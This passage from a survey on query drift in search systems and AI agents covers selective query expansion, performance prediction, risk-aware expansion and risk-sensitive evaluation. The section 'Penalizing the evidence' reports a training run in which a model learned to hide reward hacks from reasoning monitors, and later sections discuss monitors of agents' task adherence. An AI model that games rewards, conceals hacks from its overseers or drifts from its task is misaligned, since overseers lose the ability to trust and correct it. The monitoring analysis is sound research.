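An anchor affects every search, even those that rewriting wasn't harming. The system can instead rewrite the query freely, check the results for signs of drift, and go back to the typed query if it finds any. Retrieval researchers call this selective expansion. It could protect the users whom rewriting harms without reducing the benefit to everyone else, but only if the system can tell the two groups apart without relevance judgements.

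Cronen-Townsend, Zhou and Croft tested three such checks in *A Language Modeling Framework for Selective Query Expansion* (2004). They write that expansion always seems to help about as many queries as it hurts, with the gains slightly outweighing the losses. A system that treats all queries alike therefore does best on average by expanding every one, even though this gives some queries much worse results.

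### Three signs of drift

The cheapest check, clarity, needs only the first search. It measures how much the vocabulary of the retrieved documents differs from that of the whole collection:

clarity = Σ P(w|Q) × log₂[P(w|Q) / P(w|collection)], summed over all words w,

where P(w|Q) is the relevance model's estimate. A high score suggests that the first search found documents on a distinct subject, so expansion may have little to add. On 1,804 differently worded queries about 50 topics, clarity had a rank correlation of 0.50 with average precision. But a search that went well may still benefit from expansion. The queries "supercritical fluids" and "salvaging, shipwreck, treasure" had almost the same clarity, yet expansion harmed the first and helped the second.

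The overlap method searches with both the original and the expanded query, then counts how many of the original top 100 documents are still in the top 100 after expansion. Low overlap is a reason to reject the expanded results, but an ambiguous one, because expansion is meant to find documents that the original query missed. Overlap was only a little higher for "tourists, violence", which expansion helped, than for "Lyme disease", which it harmed.

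The third method, model comparison, looks at the words in the two lists instead of the documents:

1. Search with the typed query and again with the expanded query.
2. Average the word probabilities of the top 100 documents in each list, giving model A for the typed query and model B for the expanded one.
3. Pick the ten or so words that contribute most to the clarity of model A.
4. Measure how much less common those words are in model B.
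5. If the difference exceeds a threshold, show the user the typed query's results.

The score in step 4 is a weighted relative entropy, a form of KL divergence that counts only the chosen words:

score = Σ P(w|A) × log₂[P(w|A) / P(w|B)] / Σ P(w|A).

A score of 0 means the chosen words are about equally common in both lists, and a score of 1 means they are typically half as common after expansion. A negative score means they have become more common.

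Suppose the chosen words are "tires" and "recycling", and each makes up 2% of the words in the first list. If expansion cuts "tires" to 0.5% and leaves "recycling" at 2%, the score is (2 + 0)/2 = 1. If "recycling" also rises to 4%, the score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The loss of "tires" is just as bad, but the rise in "recycling" partly hides it. Something similar happened with the query "Milosevic, Mirjana Markovic", where relevant documents had to mention Markovic. Expansion made her name less common but other important words more common, so the method missed the damage.

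Cronen-Townsend and colleagues chose a threshold without relevance judgements by running 100 random one-word queries on each collection and setting the threshold so that 95% of them scored below it. On TREC 8, a test collection from an annual retrieval evaluation, the threshold was 1.52. Three of the collection's 50 queries exceeded it: "Lyme disease", "supercritical fluids" and "Greek, philosophy, stoicism". Expansion had harmed all three, because a document had to contain the exact technical terms to be relevant. The method missed "Legionnaires' disease", probably because the expanded search found documents about soldiers that also mentioned disease.

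### How well selective expansion works

The table shows average precision for model comparison with this automatic threshold. "Perfect choice" uses relevance judgements to pick the better of the two lists for each query. The last column counts the queries for which the method rejected expansion, grouped by whether expansion had clearly helped, made little difference or clearly harmed the results. A change of more than 0.05 in average precision counts as clear.

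| Collection | Always expand | Model comparison | Perfect choice | Rejected: helped / little change / harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 6 | 0.201 | 0.220 | 0.247 | 0 / 3 / 3 |
| TREC 8 | 0.272 | 0.281 | 0.301 | 0 / 0 / 3 |
| AP88–90 | 0.288 | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0 / 4 / 1 |
| TREC 5 | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.184 | 0 / 2 / 1 |
| 1,804 query variations | 0.222 | 0.222 | 0.239 | 13 / 32 / 11 |
| TREC 1+2+3 | 0.249 | 0.245 | 0.259 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
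| TREC 7 | 0.252 | 0.239 | 0.271 | 2 / 1 / 1 |

Selective expansion gave a worthwhile gain on two collections, made almost no difference on three and lowered the score on two. Even on TREC 6, its best result, it achieved only 40% of the gain possible from choosing perfectly which queries to expand.

With so few rejected queries, each one has a large effect on the average. The whole gain on TREC 8 came from three queries, which improved by an average of about 0.16 each. The automatic threshold is also deliberately conservative. On TREC 6 and TREC 8 together, expansion clearly harmed 20 queries and clearly helped 32. The method rejected six of the harmed queries and none of the helped ones. This is useful if false alarms do a lot of harm, but users still get the worse list for the other 14 harmed queries. On the 1,804 query variations, the method was no better than guessing, since it rejected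 slightly more expansions that helped than expansions that harmed.

Cronen-Townsend and colleagues compared all three methods using thresholds estimated from the relevance judgements, which a live system wouldn't have. Model comparison beat expanding every query on three of the seven collections, clarity on two and overlap on one. Clarity was the best of the three on TREC 6. On two other collections, the overlap signal pointed the wrong way. Model comparison is therefore the most promising of the three, but none is reliable across collections.

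The expanded query in these tests was a relevance model without an anchor. More cautious expansion leaves less harm to detect. Chifu, Déjean and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Limitations of Query Performance Prediction*, tested selective expansion on a news collection, using only two expansion words. BM25 scored 0.511 without expansion (higher is better), 0.5322 when every query was expanded, and 0.5325 when the best trained selector chose which queries to expand. A perfect selector would have reached only 0.539, so a better detector could have improved that system only slightly.

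### Predicting quality from a single list

Query performance prediction means estimating how good a result list is without relevance judgements. Clarity is one predictor, and another uses only the match scores. In *Predicting query performance by query-drift estimation*, Shtok, Kurland and colleagues (2012) estimate drift by the standard deviation of the scores at the top of the list. They use "query drift" more broadly than usual, to mean the presence of unrelated subjects in the results, whether or not anyone has rewritten the query.

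The common version, called normalized query commitment or NQC, is

NQC = (standard deviation of the top k scores) / (score of the whole collection),

where the system scores the collection as if it were one long document. As *Breaking Flat* (2026) explains, a wider spread is supposed to indicate better retrieval. If four documents score 10, 9, 5 and 4, two of them stand out and the standard deviation is 2.5. If they score 7.5, 7, 7 and 6.5, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is only 0.35, and nothing separates the good documents from the rest.

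Applying NQC to the tire-recycling example shows its main weakness. The standard deviation of the three documents' scores rises from 0.09 for the typed query to 0.24 after one round of feedback and 0.30 after two, because the two documents about plastic score higher and the relevant document scores lower. Dividing by the collection's score gives 0.14, 0.27 and 0.33, which suggest steady improvement even though the query is moving away from the need. Three invented documents can't test NQC in general, but they show why a predictor that uses only the current query and its results can't detect this kind of drift. If the system has rewritten the query into a clear question about plastic, a good list of documents about plastic should score well.

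Predictors also work better on some collections than on others. Chifu and colleagues measured how four standard predictors, including NQC, correlated with the quality of BM25's results. The correlations were between 0.34 and 0.41 on the news collection, but none was distinguishable from zero on a widely used set of web queries.

### Predicting the quality of an agent's searches

An agent may send several queries for one question, and nobody has judged the documents each query retrieves. Predictors are a natural substitute for such judgments. In *Am I on the Right Track?*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2025) applied them to *Search-R1* and a similar agent, R1-Searcher, on 3,610 factual questions, using three retrievers and up to four predictors per retriever.

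Predicted quality generally fell over the first five rounds. Drift would produce this decline, but Tian and colleagues favour a simpler explanation. Easy questions need only a round or two, so the averages for later rounds come mostly from hard questions. The average can therefore fall even if no individual search gets worse. Comparing early and late rounds of the same searches would help separate the two explanations.

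They also compared the predicted quality of the first query's results with the quality of the final answer. The correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.25, while predictors for ordinary search can exceed 0.5. Tian and colleagues call all of their correlations significant, but with 3,610 questions a correlation of 0.01 could easily be chance. The number of rounds, a much simpler measure, correlated more strongly with answer quality in five of the six combinations of agent and retriever. Its correlations ranged from −0.11 to −0.32, so longer searches tended to end in worse answers. But the final count isn't available until the search is over.

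In one of their examples, a predictor's score was highest for a search that had gone wrong. The user entered "chris cornell she's going to change the world", looking for the Chris Cornell song with that lyric, "Can't Change Me". The agent mistook the lyric for a song title. Its three searches are below, with the highest match score among the retrieved documents as the predictor.

| Search | Predicted quality |
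|---|---|
| Cornell's name and the lyric | 0.837 |
| The lyric alone | 0.787 |
| Who sang the supposed song | 0.851 |

The third search found pages about "Change the World", a different song, and the agent answered "Eric Clapton". A rule that stopped the search when the predicted quality score fell would have flagged the second query, which left out Cornell's name. But the score then rose to its highest value on the third query, which led to the wrong answer. All three scores were lower than those of a successful search about basketball, which were above 0.92. Comparing scores across questions might therefore have revealed the problem, though two examples are too few to set a threshold.

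Returning to the original request would not have fixed this search, because the agent's first query was almost identical to the user's words and retrieved biographical passages about Cornell that didn't answer the question. Selective expansion depends on the typed query giving an acceptable result to fall back on. When it doesn't, the system can detect drift and still have no answer.

### Searching for a high prediction

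A system can use a quality predictor only to decide when to return to the original query, without choosing among many rewrites. If it instead searches for the rewrite with the highest predicted quality, the predictor becomes a proxy objective, and the system may find queries whose quality the predictor overestimates.

Diaz (2015) did this deliberately in *Pseudo-Query Reformulation*. The system starts with the typed query and creates candidates by adding or removing a word. It predicts how well each would perform and repeats the process from the three best, to a depth of four. It considers hundreds of rewrites for each typed query, then fuses the results of the most promising. This is far stronger optimization than a single round of blind feedback.

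Diaz trained the predictor on queries with relevance judgements, which needed to resemble the mix of queries it would later be used on. Following a perfect guide through the possible rewrites would have produced too many good examples, and choosing rewrites at random would have produced too many bad ones. Diaz therefore ran the search with the current predictor, recorded the true performance of every query visited, retrained the predictor on those queries and repeated this with new topics. Each round added information about real relevance in the region the search was exploring. Gao and colleagues considered retraining reward models on fresh human judgements for a similar reason, to limit overoptimization.

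The predictor also used signals that compared each candidate with the typed query, including the similarity of their rankings and of the language in their results. These signals were consistently among the most heavily weighted in the trained model. Diaz concludes that the predictor prevented drift by favouring candidates whose results resembled those of the typed query. The weights show what the predictor relied on, but they don't measure how much drift it prevented.

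The table gives scores for the first 30 results on two news collections and one web collection. The "random" column gives scores for the same search with the predictions replaced by random numbers.

| Collection | Typed query | RM3 | Random | Predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, TREC 1 and 2 | 0.484 | 0.563 | 0.509 | 0.542 |
| News, Robust | 0.417 | 0.418 | 0.359 | 0.432 |
| Web | 0.232 | 0.232 | 0.154 | 0.244 |

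Optimizing the predictor beat the typed query on all three collections, although RM3 did better on the first. Making a detector the target therefore doesn't always ruin it. Without a useful predictor, the same search made results much worse on two of the three collections. The rewrites could only reorder documents that the typed query had already retrieved. Diaz imposed this limit for speed, but it also kept the results tied to the typed query, since no rewrite could bring in new off-topic documents.

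*As stable as you are* (Roitman, Rabinovich and Sar Shalom, 2018) uses an analysis of drift to score each document and reorders the results by that score. A system that does this can no longer use the same estimate as an independent check on the new ranking.

Tian and colleagues go further and suggest using predicted query performance as a reward when training agents. Such a reward would have favoured the Cornell agent's third query over its first. They propose it as an additional signal, so a reward for correct answers might outweigh it. But Diaz's results depended on repeatedly correcting the predictor with real relevance judgements, and a predictor that stayed fixed during an agent's training would not be corrected this way.

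### Penalizing the evidence

Training can also make a detector less useful by changing the evidence it relies on. In October 2026, Google described its safety work on a new model in Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* and in the longer *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*. The report covers what happened when training accidentally penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. Developers often read this reasoning to check whether a model is taking shortcuts such as reward hacks, which exploit flaws in how training scores a solution.

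In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) quotes figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

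If the 26% rise reflects the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end. The model would mention about 89 of the hacks at the start and about 80 at the end. Someone who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would see a 10% fall while the real number rose by a quarter. This calculation is rough because the features of a solution are only indirect evidence of hacking.

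In a comparable run where the scoring process couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. It is one comparison between small runs, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Unlike the search predictor in the Cornell example, which measured the wrong thing from the start, the model's reasoning was useful evidence until training changed it. If a monitor compares an agent's written plan with the user's request, penalizing the agent for plans that look off-task could teach it to write plans that look on-task without changing what it does. It is safer to use the monitor's warnings to stop or inspect a run and to keep them out of the reward.

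### Comparing an agent's actions with the request

The equivalent of selective expansion for an agent is a task-adherence monitor, a separate program or model that compares each proposed action with the user's request. It can record a warning, block the action or stop the run. Its usefulness depends on what share of real departures it detects and what share of acceptable actions it wrongly flags.

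The number of false alarms also depends on how often the agent departs from its task. In Bai and colleagues' game-building tests, the language-model judge classified 99.7% of GPT-6.1 Sol's sampled operations and 96.1% of Kimi K3's as serving the task. Suppose these figures are correct, each agent carries out 1,000 operations, and a monitor catches 90% of departures but wrongly flags 2% of other operations. The monitor's two rates are invented.

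| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Real departures | 3 | 39 |
| Departures caught | About 3 | About 35 |
| False alarms | About 20 | About 19 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 12% | 65% |

A monitor that is informative for an agent that often drifts would mostly raise false alarms for one that rarely does. An operator who sees seven false alarms for every real one may start to ignore them all. Agents that drift less therefore need monitors with lower false-alarm rates.

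False alarms also do more harm with agents than in search. A monitor that wrongly blocks an agent may hold up hours of work, whereas if model comparison wrongly rejects an expanded query, the user gets a slightly worse list of results and may never know. Checking only the most important actions would reduce alarms, but it would miss a departure that builds up through many harmless-looking steps.

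A monitor would also work better if it compared the agent's actions with a separate list of the user's restrictions, like the one Wang and colleagues kept. Comparing actions with the agent's first plan would flag useful changes of plan, and comparing them with its latest summary could miss violations of restrictions that the summary no longer includes.

Model comparison picks out the words that mattered in the original results and checks whether they have become rare. A monitor could likewise list the conditions in a request and check whether the current subgoal still respects each one. This check would detect when the Cornell agent dropped the singer's name. It would also raise a false alarm when an agent looking for a basketball player removed Kobe Bryant from the query after correctly ruling him out. When a condition is missing, the monitor would still need to examine the subgoal and work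 out why the agent dropped it.

### Going back after an action

Returning to the original query is easy because searching doesn't change the documents. Selective expansion runs both the original and expanded queries before the user sees anything, so the system already has the original results if it rejects the expanded ones. This requires one extra search and a comparison.

An agent often has no such result to fall back on. A search engine can run the query "copper mines" without expanding it, but an agent can't carry out a request like "build this game" without choosing subgoals. The nearest equivalent of the unexpanded results is the agent's state at the last point where its work still served the request. The agent can return to that state only if the developer has saved it and the monitor identifies when the departure began. The Cornell agent's error, for example, began when it misread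 the question, before its queries moved away from the user's words.

Restoring the request also leaves the agent's history in place, and Menon and colleagues found that an agent can inherit drift from a transcript. Returning to the request may therefore also require a cleaner context that still records what the agent has already changed.

That record matters because the agent may have to undo its earlier work. Selling the stocks that Claude 3.5 Haiku kept after its profit phase would have corrected its portfolio, though in a real market the sale wouldn't recover trading costs or any losses while it held them.

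Other actions are harder to reverse. An agent can restore a deleted file only if there is a backup, and it can't undo an email once someone has read it. If it withdraws a mistaken public post, some people will already have seen it. A monitor that detects the departure after such an action can only limit further damage.

The threshold for stopping an agent should therefore depend on the action. If p is the probability that the action departs from the request, L is the loss from letting a wrong action through and C is the cost of stopping a correct one, stopping is worthwhile when

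p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L).

If stopping a correct action is as bad as letting a wrong one through, the monitor should stop the agent when p is above 50%. If letting a wrong action through is 50 times as bad, the threshold drops to about 2%. A threshold that low will produce many false alarms, so it makes sense to use it only for actions the agent can't undo.

Developers can also make more actions reversible. A coding agent can work on a copy of a project, and an email agent can mark messages for deletion without deleting them. The monitor can then compare the proposed changes with the request before they take effect, much as selective expansion compares two lists before showing one. This works less well when the agent needs a real response to continue. An agent negotiating with a supplier can draft an offer, but it can't learn whether the supplier will accept it without sending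 it.

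## Weighing harm to individual users against average gain

A rise in average precision can hide drift because large gains on some queries outweigh the losses on others. In Mitra and colleagues' tests, blind expansion damaged 64 of 199 queries, and the people who typed those 64 did not benefit from improvements on the others. Collins-Thompson argues in *Estimating Robust Query Models with Convex Optimization* that researchers had pursued good averages without regard for the stability of individual results, and cites this instability as one significant reason why web search engines made little or no use of automatic feedback at the time.

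### Expansion as a portfolio

Collins-Thompson (2009), in *Reducing the Risk of Query Expansion via Robust Constrained Optimization*, borrows a remedy from finance. A cautious investor keeps some money in a safe asset with a known return and spreads the rest over investments that are unlikely to fail together. In search, the user's query corresponds to the safe asset, and the added words correspond to the riskier investments.

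The method works on top of any ordinary expansion method, which supplies candidate words and an estimate p of how relevant each one is. An optimizer then chooses the final weights x by minimizing

−(p · x) + (κ/2) × xᵀΣx.

The first part is the expected reward, the sum of each word's estimate times its weight. The second is the risk. Σ is a table with a risk for each word and each pair of words, and κ sets how heavily risk counts against the reward. When κ is 0, only the reward counts.

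In the earlier version of the method, a word's own risk is the sum of its squared distances from the query words. Words that tend to occur in the same documents are close together. In an invented example, the feedback documents for "recycling tires" yield "plastic", with an estimate of 0.6, and "rubber", with 0.5. "Rubber" is at a distance of 0.5 from both query words, so its risk is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. "Plastic" is at 0.5 from "recycling" but 1 from "tires", so its risk is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Ignoring pairs, the best weight is p / (κ × risk), where p is the estimate, up to a maximum of 1. With κ at 1, "rubber" gets 1.00 and "plastic" only 0.48, although "plastic" had the higher estimate.

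Collins-Thompson intends the risk for pairs to discourage redundant words, although the formula as printed penalizes unlike pairs more than similar ones.

The weights must also satisfy several constraints. Aspect balance prevents the added words from all relating to one part of the query. It treats each typed word as a separate aspect, which Collins-Thompson calls simplistic. Query support requires every typed word to keep a high weight, 0.95 out of 1 in the tests. RM3 also protects the typed words, but by taking weight away from the feedback, while query support allows many added words if they are strongly related to the query.

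If no set of weights satisfies every constraint, the system runs the typed query unchanged, which makes the method a form of selective expansion. In tests of the earlier version, the system left 17% of queries unchanged. It was more likely to do so for queries that expansion would have badly damaged, but also for those whose average precision would have risen by 75% or more.

### Fewer losses for a similar average

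The optimizer's risk term is only an estimate. Collins-Thompson introduced R-Loss to measure actual harm in the laboratory. It counts the relevant documents lost only on queries that expansion made worse, so gains on other queries can't offset the losses.

The table compares ordinary blind expansion with the risk-aware version. The last two columns count relevant documents lost from the top 20 results.

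| Collection | Average precision, no expansion | Ordinary | Risk-aware | Documents lost, ordinary | Risk-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC 1&2 | 0.176 | 0.232 | 0.235 | 117 | 27 |
| TREC 7 | 0.183 | 0.208 | 0.211 | 23 | 12 |
| TREC 8 | 0.192 | 0.222 | 0.220 | 29 | 19 |
| WT10G | 0.175 | 0.183 | 0.199 | 59 | 29 |
| Robust 2004 | 0.215 | 0.244 | 0.245 | 124 | 98 |
| GOV2 | 0.274 | 0.291 | 0.300 | 171 | 116 |

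Losses fell by between 21% and 77%, while average precision rose on five collections and fell slightly on one. On WT10G, ordinary expansion had raised the average even though it harmed slightly more queries than it helped. The risk-aware version almost eliminated the worst failures, in which a query lost more than 60% of its average precision. Gains of more than 100% also became rarer, because a system cannot greatly improve a risky query that it leaves alone.

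The paper reports a total of 700 queries, but the topic numbers it lists cover only 650 distinct queries, because Robust 2004 includes those of TREC 7 and TREC 8. Collins-Thompson also chose two of the main settings using some queries from TREC 1&2, 7 and 8, so WT10G and GOV2 are the fairest tests. Losses fell by 51% on WT10G and 32% on GOV2.

A method can also look safer just because it expands less. Risk-reward curves guard against this by plotting average gain on the vertical axis against documents lost on the horizontal axis, with a point for each feedback weight from 0 to 1. A method whose curve is higher and further to the left gives more gain for the same loss. The risk-aware method's curve was better on every collection, except for a short stretch on Robust 2004.

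Varying the constraints showed that query support strongly affected average gain but had little effect on losses. The risk values for pairs of words did more to reduce losses. Keeping the user's words in the query was therefore not enough to protect users from harmful expansions.

### A score that penalizes losses

In 2013, the Web Track of the annual TREC evaluation adopted a score that combines gains and losses. Collins-Thompson, Bennett and colleagues (2014), in *TREC 2013 Web Track Overview*, compare a system with a baseline on each query and calculate

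score = [total gains − (1 + α) × total losses] / number of queries,

with losses entered as positive amounts. When α is 0, this is the ordinary difference between the two averages. A higher α makes each loss count for more.

Suppose that, out of ten queries, seven gain 0.05 and three lose 0.04. The total gain is 0.35 and the total loss 0.12, so the mean gain is 0.023. With α at 1, losses count double and the score is (0.35 − 0.24)/10 = 0.011. With α at 5, they count six times and the score is (0.35 − 0.72)/10 = −0.037. The system scores better than the baseline if α is below about 1.9 and worse if it is higher. The data can't determine α, because α is a judgment about how much worse a loss is than an equal gain.

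Real systems show the same reversal. One 2013 TREC entry improved on the baseline by an average of 0.099, according to results published by NIST, the US agency behind TREC. Its score was −0.021 with α at 1 and −0.500 with α at 5. These figures imply an average gain of about 0.22 per query and an average loss of about 0.12, which the ordinary mean combines into one modest improvement.

The score depends on the total loss, not on how that loss is spread across queries. If one of the ten queries lost 0.12, instead of three losing 0.04 each, every score above would be unchanged, though one user would be much worse off. The average over the worst tenth of queries would show the difference, since that loss would rise from 0.04 to 0.12.

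### Harm compared with what

What counts as harm depends on the baseline. The 2013 baseline was itself a blind feedback run. If its query drifted as far as the tested system's did, the score could show no loss even if both systems served the user worse than the original query would have.

The following year's evaluation added a second baseline, which used a different ranking formula. Collins-Thompson, Macdonald and colleagues (2015), in *TREC 2014 Web Track Overview*, report that the order of the entries depended considerably on the baseline. With α at 5, all 12 entries had negative scores against both baselines. One entry scored −0.017 against the feedback baseline, the best of the 12, but −0.256 against the other, which put it ninth.

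*Risk-Sensitive Evaluation and Learning to Rank Using Multiple Baselines* argues that no single system is an adequate reference, because systems vary so much from topic to topic, and proposes a measure that uses several baselines. That makes sense for comparing search engines in general, but for query drift, the same engine's results for the typed query are a better baseline because the user would have received them without the rewrite.

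### Choosing settings and rewrites

Risk can also guide which options a system has available. Mothe and Ullah (2023), in *Selective Query Processing*, started with more than 20,000 combinations of ranking formula and expansion settings and kept 20. Their method adds one combination at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of

reward − (1 + β) × risk.

The reward is how much the new combination improves on the best one already chosen, averaged over the training queries. The risk is how much it would worsen the results if the system picked it by mistake. A second version counts the queries helped and harmed instead of measuring the size of the changes. The tests used β = 0, so losses counted no more than gains.

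These are the shares of relevant documents in the first ten results on GOV2.

| How the system chooses settings | Score |
|---|---|
| Same settings for every query | 0.62 |
| Trained selector, 20 random combinations | 0.58 |
| Same selector, 20 combinations chosen by risk | 0.73 |
| Perfect choice, 20 random combinations | 0.79 |
| Perfect choice, 20 combinations chosen by risk | 0.80 |

The two sets were almost equally good when the choices were perfect, but the set chosen by risk performed much better with a real selector, probably because a wrong choice from it did less harm. An agent's developer could apply the same idea by removing tools or strategies that do serious harm when the agent uses them at the wrong time.

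Le, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Route Me If You Can*, report harm rates for systems that choose among a user's original query and ten rewrites by language models. On 147 web queries with BM25, the queries chosen by a language-model judge scored higher on average than those chosen by a trained quality predictor (0.588 against 0.570). But the judge's choices were worse than the original query 19.0% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the predictor. The difference is only four queries, and the researchers picked the best of several predictors after seeing the results. More importantly, both selectors raised the average far above the original queries' 0.424 while harming about one query in six.

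### Reporting an agent's losses

The same method could test whether an agent's freedom to rewrite its queries or subgoals harms some users. A developer would run the agent and a simpler version without that freedom on the same tasks, several times each. The developer would then report the difference for every task, the share of tasks that got worse, the average of the worst 5%, and the overall mean.

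Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring this trade-off in *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering*. They compared an agent that searches repeatedly with a fixed system that writes several queries at once and never revises them. On 120 questions, the agent averaged 4.21 out of 5 and the fixed system 4.12, but the agent did better on 41 questions, worse on 44 and equally well on 35.

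The paper doesn't calculate the TREC score, but we can do so from its figures. Always taking the better of the two answers would give an average of 4.45. The agent's gains over the fixed system therefore average 0.33 per question and its losses 0.24. With α at 1, its score is 0.33 − 2 × 0.24, or about −0.15. The agent is the better choice only if a loss matters less than about 1.4 times as much as an equal gain. A language model graded the answers, and some of the differences are probably noise.

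At least one of the losses was a case of query drift. The question was how much net customs revenue was actually transferred to Fujian, and the correct answer was 340,000 taels. In its second search, the agent looked for the broader "total amount allocated" instead of the final total. It found a separate, later transfer, added three transfers together and answered 1,100,000. It scored 2.00 on this question, while the fixed system scored 4.75.

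Other evaluations publish results for each task but vary something other than the agent's freedom to rewrite. *SkillsBench* (2026) tests coding agents with and without "skills", which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent loads when needed. It reports the change for each task and model, including a few losses. In *Counterfactual Trace Auditing of LLM Agent Skills* (2026), skills raised the average pass rate over 49 tasks by only 0.34 percentage points. The pass rate didn't change on 45 tasks and fell by 20 points on one. Each figure comes from one run with the skill and one without, so that fall may be chance.

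A few researchers focus on the worst outcomes. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) plots how high an agent's risk costs rise in the rarest cases. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because averaging could hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves safely the other 99%.

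In *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) optimize tail performance. They had a language model write programs that decide which requests to admit to a limited-capacity batch. The baseline admitted requests in order of arrival. The table compares two objectives, and negative numbers are results worse than the baseline.

| Objective | Average improvement | Streams of requests that got worse | Average change in the worst 5% |
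|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference from baseline | 29.8% | 7.5% | −9.2% |
| Mean of the worst 5% of differences | 12.3% | Under 0.01% | +6.0% |

Programs written to optimize the mean turned away low-value requests to wait for better ones, which wasted capacity when a stream ended early. Searching for difficult training examples didn't solve this while the objective remained the mean. On this problem, protecting the tail reduced the average improvement by more than half, but on two other problems the tail objective also produced better averages. These tests used programs, not agents that change their subgoals, and each program can easily be run on thousands of examples.

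### Harms that are hard to measure

Retrieval researchers can count losses because they have relevance judgements, and every loss is on the same scale. Agent evaluations have far less data per task. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (2026) reanalysed 8,769 trials from *SkillsBench*. With at most three trials per condition, a loss on a single task was detectable only if it exceeded roughly 24 to 30 points, and no task showed a significant loss. Yet the combinations of task and agent that had appeared to get worse still lost 6.9 points on average in separate trials. Some of the harm was therefore real, but there was too little data to identify which tasks were affected.

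A weak baseline can hide harm too. In 60% of the task and agent combinations in the reanalysis, the agent never succeeded without skills, so adding them couldn't lower its score. If a simpler agent that never revises its subgoals fails most tasks, comparing against it will make revision look harmless.

There is also no agreed scale for harm. Rabanser and colleagues use

safety = 1 − P(violation) × average severity,

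with severities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. Changing the lowest weight to 0.1 would raise the second agent's score to 0.996 and make it look safer than the first. The researchers chose these weights, and a language model judges the violations. A changed subgoal could cost one user an hour and another a deleted archive, and no set of relevance judgements can convert one into the other.

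The worst harms may be too rare to appear in testing. If an agent does something disastrous in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of including a case. A developer would need about 30,000 runs without a disaster to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000, and a single run in Bai and colleagues' game-building test typically took hours. Averaging the worst 5% of outcomes doesn't solve the problem, because a one-in-10,000 disaster makes up only one in 500 of those outcomes.

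## Asking the user

Filters, anchors and detectors use only the typed query, the documents and, for an agent, its own record of the task, so they can't supply a detail that the user never gave. Inverse reward design has the same limit, since it infers a hidden aim from a reward that someone has already written. Otero and Parapar's filter worked much better with a full description of each topic, but in a live search only the user can provide such a description.

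### Marking documents and choosing words

In true relevance feedback, which blind feedback imitates, the user supplies some of this information by marking documents. Interactive expansion requires more from the user, who decides which of the system's suggested words to add to the query.

*Query exhaustivity, relevance feedback and search success* (Vakkari, Jones and colleagues, 2004) tested whether that extra choice helps. Twenty-six students searched for four set topics, such as the damage that ultraviolet light from the sun can do to eyes, and marked the documents they thought relevant. For half the students, the system then automatically added the 15 best words from those documents. The other half could delete words from the list first. The study therefore compares two ways of using real feedback.

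| Average per search | Automatic | Interactive |
|---|---|---|
| Words typed in the first query | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| Words in the query after one expansion | 15 | 9.3 |
| Relevant documents found by the first expansion | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Relevant documents found by all expansions | 2.1 | 4.0 |

The difference in the last row is statistically significant, but letting users choose the words may not have caused it. The interactive group typed longer queries from the start, and it ran 29 of the 40 searches that continued past the first expansion. In an analysis that also included the number of rounds, the type of expansion did not predict success. The best predictor was how many aspects of the topic the query covered.

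Users can also cause drift by marking the wrong documents. After the first search, the students marked between two and three documents that the official assessors also considered relevant, and the paper's figures imply another one or two that the assessors did not. After the first expansion, wrong marks were about as common as right ones. Deleting words could also do harm, apparently when a student removed the only words for one aspect of the topic. But these students were searching for someone else's topics, and some of their mistakes may have come from misunderstanding the assignment. People running their own searches have a better idea of what they want.

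### When a question is worth asking

Kumaran and Allan (2008), in *Adapting information retrieval systems to user queries*, studied how often asking the user helps. They offered users shorter versions of long queries and sets of extra words for short ones. The possible gains were large. Keeping only the words for Britain and Argentina in the query "Define Argentine and British international relations" raised its average precision from 0.424 to 0.626. But when the system chose the shorter versions itself, mean average precision over 150 queries fell from 0.243 to 0.182 at best.

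They therefore asked people to choose. Twelve participants each worked through 50 queries. For each query, participants saw ten options, each with a snippet of the top document it would retrieve, and they could reject all ten. The table averages the results over the participants.

| | Shorter versions of long queries | Extra words for short queries |
|---|---|---|
| Queries for which a participant chose an option | 34 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
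| Choices that beat the baseline | 17 | 14 |
| Participants whose average precision rose | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |

The baseline for short queries already included blind expansion, which left less room for improvement. In both cases, only slightly more than half of the options people chose were better than the baseline. Most of the average gain came from large improvements on a small share of queries, and often none of the ten options beat the original. In a larger set of 249 queries, even the best option would have added less than 0.025 for about 150 of them.

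A system that asks every time wastes much of its users' effort. Kumaran and Allan's rule for long queries is to ask only if the query has 16 words or fewer and the scores of the options vary widely. In simulations on three collections, the rule skipped 40% to 44% of the questions and lowered average precision by 3% to 6% compared with always asking, which was still clearly better than never asking. Automatic detectors of poor results could also trigger a question, but they estimate whether a search is going badly, not whether any of the available options would fix it.

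Search engines seldom offer interactive expansion. White and Marchionini suggest in *Examining the Effectiveness of Real-Time Query Expansion* that this is because it doesn't fit into what searchers already do, such as looking through results, and because it may not appear when they need it most, while they are writing the first query.

### When the user's aim changes

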